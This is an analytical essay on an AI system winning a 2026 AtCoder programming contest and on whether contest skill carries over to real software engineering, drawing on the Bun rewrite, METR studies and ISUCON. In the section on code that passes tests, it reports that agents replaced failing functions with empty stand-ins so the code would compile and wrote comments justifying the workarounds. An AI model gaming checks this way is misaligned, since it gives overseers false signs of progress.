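Cost is harder to judge. OpenAI did publish a figure for different work a few weeks later, when it used a newer model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported that the company put the cost of each at under $2,000. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

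At that rate, five problems would cost up to $10,000. This figure illustrates how a cost comparison might go and isn't an estimate for Tokyo. If a top programmer costs $200 an hour, one finalist would cost $1,400 for seven hours, and all twelve would cost $16,800. At $10,000, the system would cost about seven times as much as one finalist but less than all twelve. None of the twelve solved problem C or E in those seven hours, so those two problems have no human cost to compare.

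AtCoder's judge ran everyone's submitted programs, so the two sides had equal computing power at that stage, but they used very different amounts to write the programs. Ars Technica's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025) reported that all competitors in the previous year's final, including OpenAI, used identical hardware provided by AtCoder. That almost certainly doesn't include the machines that ran OpenAI's model, since a model of that kind needs far more computing power than a contestant's computer has.

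Nvidia's run at the 2026 informatics olympiad gives an idea of the possible scale. In tests on the 2025 problems, the model that Ficek and colleagues trained for the contest produced about 84,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The system could make up to 1,800 attempts at each problem, or about 150 million tokens at that length. Someone reading 250 words a minute for the full five hours of a contest day would read 75,000 words, roughly the length of one attempt. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe their result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits but not equal resources, a description that also fits the Tokyo match.

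OpenAI's system may have been hundreds of copies of a model working at once, which is closer to a team than to a person, so "one against one" may not describe the match well. The algorithm results give some idea of how a human team would have done, because even together the twelve finalists solved only problems A, B and D. A real team might have done better by dividing up the problems, since the finalists presumably spent many of their combined 84 working hours on the same ideas.

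### What OpenAI has disclosed

Most public information about the system, including its small harness and lack of internet access, comes from Minaiev's comments on the livestream, which The Decoder reported. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release to the public.

"Small" describes the software, not the amount of computing power it used. Simple changes to a harness can also have large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games with a harness that let the model keep its earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the benchmark's official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

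Minaiev said that most of the Tokyo problems would have been out of reach six months earlier, which suggests that the harness wasn't the whole explanation. OpenAI could already run a model many times in parallel then. If more attempts had been enough, the older model could probably have solved the problems, so the model itself must have improved a good deal.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of parallel runs, the hardware, the cost or the amount of human involvement. It was somewhat more open about the 2025 ICPC World Finals. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the company had used no purpose-built harness, and explained which model wrote the solutions and which chose among them. A colleague later confirmed that the models could run their code but couldn't use the internet.

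| | OpenAI at ICPC 2025 | OpenAI at AtCoder 2026 | Nvidia at IOI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 and an experimental model | Comparable to GPT-5.6 | Named and described, with release planned |
| Harness | None built for the purpose | "Small" | Described step by step |
| Programs written per problem | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to 1,800 |
| How the system chose what to submit | The experimental model chose | Not disclosed | Grouped similar programs, then ran tests that the model had written |
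| Processors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to 760 |

Human involvement is the most important of these gaps. In 2025 OpenAI's model competed in the heuristic final without human help, and nothing reported about 2026 suggests that people helped it then. But OpenAI employs former champions such as Minaiev. If one of them had been able to steer the system away from a bad approach, the finalists would have been competing against a human-AI team.

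### How parallel attempts help

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, twenty attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4%. A system that can make a hundred attempts could look almost infallible on problems that its model gets right one time in twenty.

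Real attempts aren't independent, because they come from the same model and tend to go wrong in the same ways. In an extreme case, the model might have learned the key technique for only one problem in ten, with a 50% chance per attempt on that problem and no chance on the other nine. A single attempt at a random problem would then succeed 5% of the time, but more attempts would help only with the one problem in ten.

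| Attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Chance if the model knows the technique for one problem in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

Real systems fall in between. Ficek and colleagues found that the general version of their larger model scored 304 out of 600 on the 2025 olympiad with one attempt per problem, and 505 when they took the best of 200 attempts on each part of each problem. That is a large gain, but all 200 attempts usually failed on the parts worth the remaining 95 points.

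A correct program also earns no points unless the system submits it. The score of 505 depends on the judge checking all 200 programs. When the same model wrote 200 programs but could submit only ten, it averaged 343.9. Many of the programs it needed were among the 200, but the system failed to select them.

OpenAI had the same difficulty at the 2024 olympiad. According to the company's announcement, which the Codeforces user sberens quoted, the system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50 of them. It chose them using the public tests, tests the model wrote and a learned scoring function, and scored 213 points. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team later shared the best programs from a run with 10,000 submissions. They scored 362.14, enough for a gold medal.

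Better selection and more computing power can both narrow this gap. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a selection method that Nvidia's team later adapted for the 2026 olympiad. The method's scores rose consistently with more computing power.

Picking out the right attempt was easier in Tokyo, and parallel attempts are most useful when they are easy to check. In the algorithm final, wrong submissions carried almost no penalty, so the system could submit attempts to find out which was correct. In the heuristic final, it could run two programs on the same test inputs and keep the one that scored better.

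In its rules for heuristic contests, AtCoder (2025) banned human contestants from gaining this advantage by automatically generating many candidate solutions with AI and selecting among them. It gave the example of a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the results, which is the k = 100 case above. AtCoder feared a "pay-to-win" contest in which money or computing power decides the outcome. Its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) applied the ban to all later heuristic contests, whatever their length.

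OpenAI's harness presumably did something very similar. This would be unfair in a championship between people. The exhibition result is still real, but the winner was a model plus a method that AtCoder doesn't let human contestants use.

### Which objections could reverse the result

OpenAI sponsored the event that its own system competed in. It had a commercial interest in winning, and it controls most of the information about how it won. The sponsorship could reverse the result only if it led to a breach of the match conditions, such as early access to the problems.

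There is no sign that OpenAI's sponsorship affected the scores, and the hours the system needed for problems D and E are evidence against it. OpenAI also sponsored the 2025 final, and lost. In 2026 the organisers even favoured the humans in their choice of heuristic problem. Sponsorship is a better reason to distrust the publicity and want the missing details than to doubt the scores.

The match was also small, with six problems and twelve people in each division, and the choice of problems can matter a lot. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with human contestants on three olympiad tasks. The average contestant scored between 36.84 and 38.45 out of 100 on every task, while the AI's average ranged from 24.88 on one to 67.04 on another. A comparison based on only one of those tasks could have been misleading.

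The algorithm result is sturdier than that. Take away any one of the five problems and the system still wins:

| Problem removed | OpenAI's system | Best possible human score |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 7,400 | 3,400 |
| C | 6,800 | 4,300 |
| D | 5,800 | 1,800 |
| E | 5,800 | 4,300 |

Only without both C and E would tour1st have drawn level, at 4,300 points each, and then the time penalty would have decided it.

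The heuristic contest had one problem, so there is no similar check, but a rough calculation helps a little. If the system had been no better or worse than the twelve finalists, it would have had a 1 in 13 chance of winning each contest and a 1 in 169 chance of winning both. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the two wins together, but 1 in 13 isn't low enough to rule it out for the heuristic contest alone. The size of the lead in that contest, as Dębiak judged it, makes luck less likely.

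Six problems are far too few to show how often the system would win. It might beat the same finalists 99 times in 100, or lose whenever a heuristic problem depends on an unusual idea. The small number of finalists matters less, since they were close to the strongest field AtCoder could have assembled. Dębiak and the top heuristic qualifier were missing, but Dębiak's own estimate gives little reason to think either would have won.

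Humans also get tired, as Dębiak did in 2025, and machines don't. But fatigue can't explain the algorithm result, because OpenAI's system had passed the best final human score after about three hours, when the finalists were still fairly fresh. Fatigue probably mattered more over the two days of heuristic work, although the finalists had a night to recover. Stamina is a real advantage when work has to be done by a deadline, but the difference in stamina makes it harder to judge which side had the better ideas.

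The last objection is that the finalists had to work without AI, which many programmers now use every day. This is almost certainly true of the algorithm final. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended a ban on generative AI to the Grand Contests, from which the algorithm finalists qualify. The rules allow AI only for translating the problems and also restrict internet searches. It is less certain that the heuristic finalists had to work without AI. AtCoder's general rules at the time let contestants ask AI for ideas and code, as long as they didn't automate the search, but the main list of rules for the final doesn't mention AI help for the humans.

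Even with help from AI, no finalist could have scored more than 8,300 points, the maximum. At best, someone could have tied with the system and won by finishing sooner. The heuristic final had no maximum score, so a finalist with the same tools might have won it. But that would have been a different match, and it wouldn't change who was better in this one.

### Programmers working with AI

Nobody in Tokyo tested a top programmer working with AI against AI alone. The programmer might add an idea the model wouldn't have found or notice early that an approach was hopeless, but might also slow the system down or overrule it when it was right. A heuristic contest would test this better than an algorithm contest, where a human can only improve on a perfect AI score by helping the system finish faster.

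No contest of 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly. AtCoder came close in July 2025, when it ran a public version of that year's algorithm final. AtCoder (2025) announced on Codeforces that there were no restrictions on the use of AI, but it hid the standings, so there is no public ranking to show what people with AI could do.

The closest evidence comes from a December 2025 contest, which Sakana AI's agent won working alone. The rules at the time let human participants ask AI for strategies, have it write code from a description and use it to fix bugs.

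The result is weak evidence that a person with ordinary AI help doesn't necessarily beat AI alone. Nobody knows how many of the participants used AI, or how well they used it, and AtCoder barred them from the automated trial and error that the agent relied on.

By the summer of 2026 those rules were becoming hard to follow. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (July 2026) noted that some chat services had begun to test and improve their code repeatedly after a single ordinary prompt. A contestant could therefore break the ban on automated loops without meaning to.

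In August, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) went further and banned conversational AI from short heuristic contests, starting on 29 August. Contestants may still use certain code-completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as they type. One reason AtCoder gave for the ban was that more expensive AI plans may offer better models, longer reasoning and more attempts.

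For long heuristic contests, AtCoder plans a Human Only Division and a With AI Division, though it hasn't announced a date. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would be the only AI contestants could use. That would give everyone the same AI budget, which wasn't attempted in the Tokyo match. If AtCoder also entered the official AI on its own, with the same number of credits, the standings would show whether a top programmer still adds anything to it.

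## Whether contest skill carries over to software engineering

In 2022 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaCode, a system that could solve some contest problems, and commenters on the forum Hacker News began to worry about programming careers. In *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, Shore replied that algorithms and mathematics are "a very small part of this work". AI has since won the AtCoder finals, but people still disagree, with much the same arguments.

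### The arguments for and against carry-over

The argument for carry-over has three premises:

1. The problems at contest finals are the hardest programming there is.
2. A system that can do the hardest programming can also do easier programming.
3. Most software engineering is easier programming.

If all three are true, OpenAI's system can do most of what software engineers do. People often reason this way about human contestants, and they are usually right, because anyone who can solve AtCoder's problem D also has ordinary human abilities, such as noticing that a request makes no sense and asking a colleague about it. An AI system might lack those abilities, so a contest win is weaker evidence of its other skills.

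The argument against carry-over starts from what contests leave out:

1. Contestants receive a full specification, while engineers often have to find out what people want.
2. An automatic judge decides whether a contest program is right. Engineers have tests that catch only some mistakes, and other people may have to accept the code.
3. Contest programs are small and self-contained, while engineers usually change one part of a large system.
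4. Nobody maintains a contest program, while a company may run the same code for decades.
5. Skill at the part of programming that contests test says little about skill at the rest.

The argument depends on that last premise, though people rarely state it. An exam can pick out good students without covering the whole course, and a contest might pick out good engineers in the same way.

Shore's version relies mostly on the lack of a specification in real programming work. Shore thinks the core of programming is analysing what people want and expressing it clearly, in a form that is easy to change later. Even if AlphaCode's successors learned to do real programming work, someone would still have to define the problem for them.

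Siddhartha Rai, who leads software teams, writes in *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* (*Communications of the ACM*) that a leading model can easily write a textbook sorting algorithm. To write a useful one, he says, it needs information about what the records are, which field to sort by, where the data comes from and what happens to the result. That information is often scattered across several documents or known only to the people who designed the system.

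### A contest problem and a bug report

Shore's article includes one of the problems that AlphaCode solved. The program receives two strings of letters, s and t. A typist goes through s one letter at a time and either types each letter or presses Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t, and NO otherwise. From "ababa", for example, the typist can get "ba" but not "bb".

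The solution works backwards from the ends of s and t. If the last letters match, the program crosses off both. If they don't, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also deleted an earlier letter, so the program crosses off two letters of s. With "ababa" and "bb", it crosses off two letters to leave "aba", then two more to leave "a", which doesn't match either, so the answer is NO. The problem statement contains everything a contestant needs, including the maximum length of the strings.

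Now suppose an engineer at an online shop receives the message "some customers are charged twice". The cause, which nobody knows yet, is that the shop's server sends a payment company a second request for the money if it gets no reply to the first within ten seconds. Occasionally the first request succeeded and the reply was just late, so the customer pays twice.

The engineer first has to find out what "charged twice" means. Some customers may have seen a temporary hold on their account that will disappear in a few days, and others may have bought the same thing twice on purpose. Then the engineer has to find the code that repeats the request, which might be in a shared component that also sends emails and books couriers.

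Removing the repeat would stop the double charges, but the shop would lose every order whose first request really had failed. A better fix is to send the same order number with each request, so the payment company can recognise and ignore repeats.

It is also hard to tell whether the fix has worked. Suppose the fault double-charges one order in 20,000. If the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing no double charges would stay above 5% until about 60,000 orders had gone through, which would take a month at a shop with 2,000 orders a day. The engineer can get an answer sooner by simulating a late reply, but only after working out that late replies are the cause.

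| Stage | The Backspace problem | "Some customers are charged twice" |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | Read the problem statement | Talk to the support team, check payment records and decide what counts as a double charge |
| Locating the relevant code | There isn't any yet | Search the checkout and every component it uses |
| Changing it safely | Nothing else depends on the program | Emails and courier bookings may depend on the same code |
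| Proving it works | Submit it to the judge | Simulate a late reply, then watch about 60,000 orders |
| Living with it | Nobody runs it again | Refund customers, and keep the fix working if the shop changes payment company |

Contest skill is of some use for the bug report. To find the fault, someone has to notice that the shop's server can't distinguish a late reply from a failed request, and contestants constantly practise looking for awkward cases like that. But most of the stages also need information that no problem statement provides.

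### Rewrites that come with a specification

In 2026 engineers used AI agents for some very large projects. Two of the best documented, both translations of an existing program into another programming language, help separate the premises.

The first was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run.

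Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner did it in 11 days with an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the company had an interest in a good result, but the code is public and anyone can run it.

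Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

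None of the new code worked at first. After some reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's setup divided among the copies. Once the program could run, the copies worked through the failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

By then the project looked a lot like a contest. If a copy of the model didn't know what a function should do, it could read the old function. The old program was therefore a complete specification, though a very long one. The project also had an automatic judge, because Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript instead of Zig and the same tests could check the new version. The tests included more than a million checks.

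The second project was at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Its engineers moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Toub is an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

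GitHub's engineers worked more gradually than Sumner. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the project took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that can be reviewed before they are added to a program. The team replaced one component at a time and released 135 versions along the way. The AI cost about $120,000 and Toub spent three weeks on the work, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). Toub thought the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

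Speed also removes one of the main reasons rewrites used to fail, because the old program hardly has time to change in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the usual pattern: a team estimates nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program that the new one then needs too, and the work can take more than two years.

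These projects are strong evidence that a program's size alone no longer stops AI from writing it. Both programs were far larger than anything in a contest, their parts depended on one another, and people rely on the results. But each project started with a working program that settled most questions about what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites especially suitable for agents, and that new products are harder because nobody can fully check whether, say, a screen feels right or a feature should exist.

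Agents can also write large programs from scratch. OpenAI describes a project that began with no human-written code and grew to about a million lines in five months. Three engineers directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent | OpenAI's new project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A working Zig program | A working TypeScript program | No human-written code |
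| Size of the result | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines | About a million lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | Five months |
| Engineers | One | Mostly one, with a team's support | Three |

OpenAI's project shows that agents don't need an old program to copy. But three engineers told them what to build, so people still supplied the specification, in smaller pieces. The project took far longer than the Bun port, perhaps partly because the engineers had to decide what to build as they went. Differences in the models and in how many copies of them ran at once could also explain some of the gap.

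Some experts doubt that success with rewrites will extend to the old systems that governments and banks most want to replace. Microsoft once advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line program in months.

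Sumner beat the literal terms of Microsoft's target, since the port added just over a million lines in 11 days. But Bun had very thorough tests, and Sumner, who designed it, was directing the work. Many old systems have few tests, and the people who understood them have retired. An agent can read such a system's code, but it has no reliable way to check that its translation behaves the same way.

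### Code that passes the tests

Even Bun's tests didn't catch every fault. The new version passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner accepted it, but it still had 19 known faults that the old version didn't have.

One bug came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The line was an assertion, which checks that something is true while the program runs. In Bun's Zig code, the assertion also added a file to a list. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the version users receive, so that version never added the file and failed for some users, even though the program worked for its developers.

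Another fault came from a temporary value that the model put in and never replaced. It reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but none of the tests did.

Sumner's team has fixed all 19 faults and says the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one. That is a good result by normal standards. In an AtCoder algorithm contest, though, a program that passes every test earns its points, and nobody discovers any faults the tests missed.

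The agents also sometimes satisfied a check without doing the task. When Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile, the model replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Empty functions compile, so the error count fell without any progress on the program. The model also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Once someone noticed, Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

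METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often a fix passes automatic tests but still isn't good enough. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from twelve popular Python projects, where the tests decide whether an AI system has fixed each fault. According to Epoch AI, most of the faults are simple.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the twelve projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a human or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

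Human reviewers aren't consistent either. METR also gave the maintainers the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The "roughly half" estimate already includes this adjustment.

Some rejections were about style, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change broke other parts of the program or passed the tests for the reported fault without fixing it.

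Tests can also reject valid fixes. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in such benchmarks come from one particular human fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them. METR found little sign of this in its own sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 faults and found only one fault where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

METR's results also weaken the case for carry-over. One of its five models was GPT-5, which solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. The human fixes in SWE-bench Verified change about 17 lines on average, and any ICPC finalist would find most of them easier than a world final problem. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, and the maintainers rejected many changes from all five models. A model could therefore rank among the world's best at contest problems and still write small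 fixes that maintainers wouldn't accept.

That was true of the models of 2025 but may not be now. Even then, METR didn't regard the failures as a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from a maintainer and try again. METR thought better instructions could probably solve many of the problems, as they did with Bun's empty functions.

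### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if contest skill carried over fully, because programmers with access to the best models should then get much more done.

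That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect, but METR said the true speed-up was probably larger.

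AI's popularity was causing problems for the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 47 hours with AI and 65 without, a saving of 28%. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the other nine take 45 hours either way, and the trial would show no benefit.

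METR has since run a pilot that gave everyone the same task, so that nobody could choose what to leave out. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

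Every participant in the pilot had AI, so the pilot measures the difference between two models and can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. The task also resembled a heuristic contest, since participants had one program to improve and a score showing how well they were doing.

A better model made much less difference in a study of everyday work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied developers who lost access to a model. In June 2026 a US export control order made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, three days after developers had started using it. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks.

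Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of their pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (confidence interval -1.4 to 4.3). The developers didn't open fewer pull requests without the model. Hua also studied upgrades from one model to the next and found that developers who switched completed about 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

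Better models may still make a difference to real work. In the weeks before the upgrades, projects were already accepting 94.5% of the developers' pull requests within seven days, so the acceptance rate had little room to rise. A better model could also help someone take on harder or more valuable work without changing the number of pull requests. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked AI users separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work was.

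Hua's most surprising finding may be that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were accepted by the person who wrote them and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Many public projects belong to one person, so this isn't typical of large companies. But it means a lot of software is never reviewed by the kind of maintainer who rejected half the changes in METR's study.

The best evidence of AI speeding up a whole organisation comes from Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. The main result, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

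The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

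This finding partly supports both sides. METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, like those in contests, so the finding doesn't show that models are improving as quickly at vague or messy work. But researchers improving an AI model have to decide what to try and interpret ambiguous results, so their work isn't a contest problem. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up that work considerably.

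### A contest with unrestricted AI

ISUCON is a Japanese contest that falls between AtCoder and real engineering. Teams of up to three people receive a slow web service and have eight hours to make it as fast as possible. In 2026 the organisers let teams use AI without restrictions. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), a review of the problem and the contest by a member of the team that set the problem, explains the decision.

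The ISUCON setters had discussed banning or limiting AI, but a ban would have been practically impossible to enforce. They also felt that the fastest team should win, whatever means it used. They worried, though, that the contest would come down to who spent the most on coding agents. Many people who practised on old ISUCON problems reported that their agents soon beat the original winning scores.

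The setters therefore tried to design a problem where human judgement would still matter. They assumed AI could easily make code faster, so they wanted the problem to require more than that. They also put important information outside the source code, where an agent that read only the code would miss it. But they didn't want a guessing game, so the difficulties had to come from a realistic situation.

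The service was a photo-sharing network called ISUReal, with users in Asia, Europe and America. Each team had four servers in three regions, but at the start all three regions shared one database in Asia. Each message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. Simulated users who got a quick response invited up to two friends each, while those who waited two seconds or more invited nobody. Some users were malicious, and teams could identify them only from the server's logs.

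One traditional ISUCON task, fixing an "N+1" fault, was missing. In this fault, a page that shows 50 photos queries the database once for the list and then once more for each photo's owner, making 51 requests where two would do. AI agents now fix this almost instantly, so it no longer separates good teams from bad ones. The fault would also have made the service very slow at the start, because 51 requests in a row, with a delay of 100 milliseconds each, take at least 5.1 seconds.

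The setters' intended best solution was to keep each region's data in the memory of a server in that region, so that users rarely had to wait for messages from elsewhere. Teams had to redesign the service to do this, and had to decide early enough to finish the redesign. According to whywaita, an agent without the right information would tend to optimise the wrong thing.

856 teams registered, and 662 completed at least one scored run. The teams made 37,568 runs, about 44 for each registered team. AI agents also seem to have written some of the 118 questions sent to the organisers. These questions quoted the relevant rules, gave times in both Japanese and universal time, and included promises to do nothing until the organisers gave permission. One team sent three of them in about eight minutes.

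ISUCON still had an automatic score, so it couldn't test what happens when nobody knows whether a change is an improvement. It is better evidence about size and missing information. The setters gave up on code optimisation as a test of human skill and moved the difficulty into things like network delays and logs. It is harder to say whether people added much there. A fair test would compare agents working alone, with full access to the servers and logs, against teams that also had human members.

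### Which premises still hold

The argument that contest skill carries over to software engineering is still weak in late 2026, although its conclusion is closer to the truth than it was a year earlier. GPT-5's record shows that a model can solve extremely hard contest problems without being equally good at other, easier kinds of programming. AI can now do a great deal of software engineering, but the evidence for this comes from projects such as Bun and GitHub's rewrite, and the result in Tokyo would not have been enough to infer it safely.

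However, the premise about small programs is now much weaker, because agents have handled programs of 800,000 lines or more when they had good tests or people to direct them.

A weaker version of the premise about judging is true. Tests still miss bugs, and agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. But human reviewers also disagree, and many programmers accept their own code without outside review. AI can be useful without being perfect, as human programmers are.

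The missing specification is the best remaining reason to doubt that contest wins carry over to software engineering. An agent with access to the shop's systems could plausibly trace the double charges to late replies and test a fix. Agents sent questions to ISUCON's organisers, which suggests that they can also ask when something is unclear. But someone at the shop still has to decide whether a temporary hold counts as a double charge, and whether to refund customers who haven't complained. An agent could suggest answers to these questions, but a better algorithm wouldn't settle them.

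Contest skill has also become harder to dismiss as a sign of other programming skill. The model in Tokyo was comparable to GPT-5.6, and many people use such general models for ordinary programming. The same improvements in reasoning probably help with both contests and everyday work. The Tokyo result is therefore some evidence of wider ability, though much less direct than a test on real engineering work.

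Maintenance is the premise with the least evidence either way. The early signs from Bun are good. Sumner chose an almost line-by-line translation so that the team would recognise its own code, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of Claude Code. But about 4% of the new code is in sections where Rust's compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory checks, and the team still plans to rewrite much of that. The oldest of this code has been in use for only a few months, so nobody yet knows how easy it will be to change in five years.

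## What it would mean for programmers to be obsolete

The newsletter Understanding AI wrote in July 2026 that the Tokyo finals were "probably the last time humans had a realistic shot" at beating the best AI models in a programming contest. It pointed out that models already find impressive solutions much faster than people do, and that future models will be better. But it also said that human programmers aren't obsolete, "at least not yet".

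The prediction about contests looks sound, at least for algorithm contests, where nobody can beat a perfect score. Heuristic contests are a little less predictable, and a contest that tightly limited the AI's computing power could be much closer.

The verdict about programmers is harder to assess, because people use "obsolete" to mean quite different things.

### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Calling programmers obsolete could mean that a machine outperforms them at some task, that the work can be done without them, or that they are no longer worth what they cost to employ. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, though they are easy to confuse.

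Calculators have outperformed accountants at arithmetic for half a century, and companies still need accountants to decide which payments count as income and which year they belong to. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote a processor's instructions more or less by hand. Compilers, which translate a more readable language into those instructions, gradually took over that task and now do it far faster than any person, while programmers moved on to deciding what the readable version should do.

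OpenAI's system outperformed the finalists at finding fast algorithms and at optimisation. That alone doesn't remove the need for someone at the online shop to decide what counts as a double charge.

It is less obvious that people could be worth employing when nobody needs them. Imagine an agent that can do everything a programmer does, only faster:

| Task | Agent | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Build a small feature | 1 hour | 10 hours |
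| Deal with a fault report | 1 hour | 2 hours |

If the company has a limited number of agent hours and a long list of features to build, it should still give the programmer the fault reports. The programmer can handle 20 in a 40-hour week, which frees 20 agent hours, enough to build 20 more features. Economists call this comparative advantage, because the programmer is worse than the agent at both tasks but less so at fault reports.

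Comparative advantage means there is always something useful for a person to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. The company could rent 20 more agent hours instead of hiring the programmer, so it won't pay the programmer more than those hours cost. If an agent hour costs $100, the company would pay up to $2,000 a week. If it costs $5, the limit is $100 a week, and hardly anyone would take the job.

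People can also stop being worth employing even if no machine outperforms them. A professional translator would translate a customer's review of a kettle better than most software, but no shop will pay $30 for that when the software costs almost nothing. Similarly, a programmer could lose work to a system that would have come last in Tokyo, if the system was cheap and the customer would accept lower quality.

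Companies may have a reason to avoid hiring beginners even while they still need experienced engineers. A new graduate may cost more than their work is worth for the first year or so, especially if an agent can do the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on. Each company can save money by letting others train beginners and hiring them later. If every company does this, there will eventually be too few experienced engineers to hire, unless AI has taken over their work by then.

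### The chess comparison

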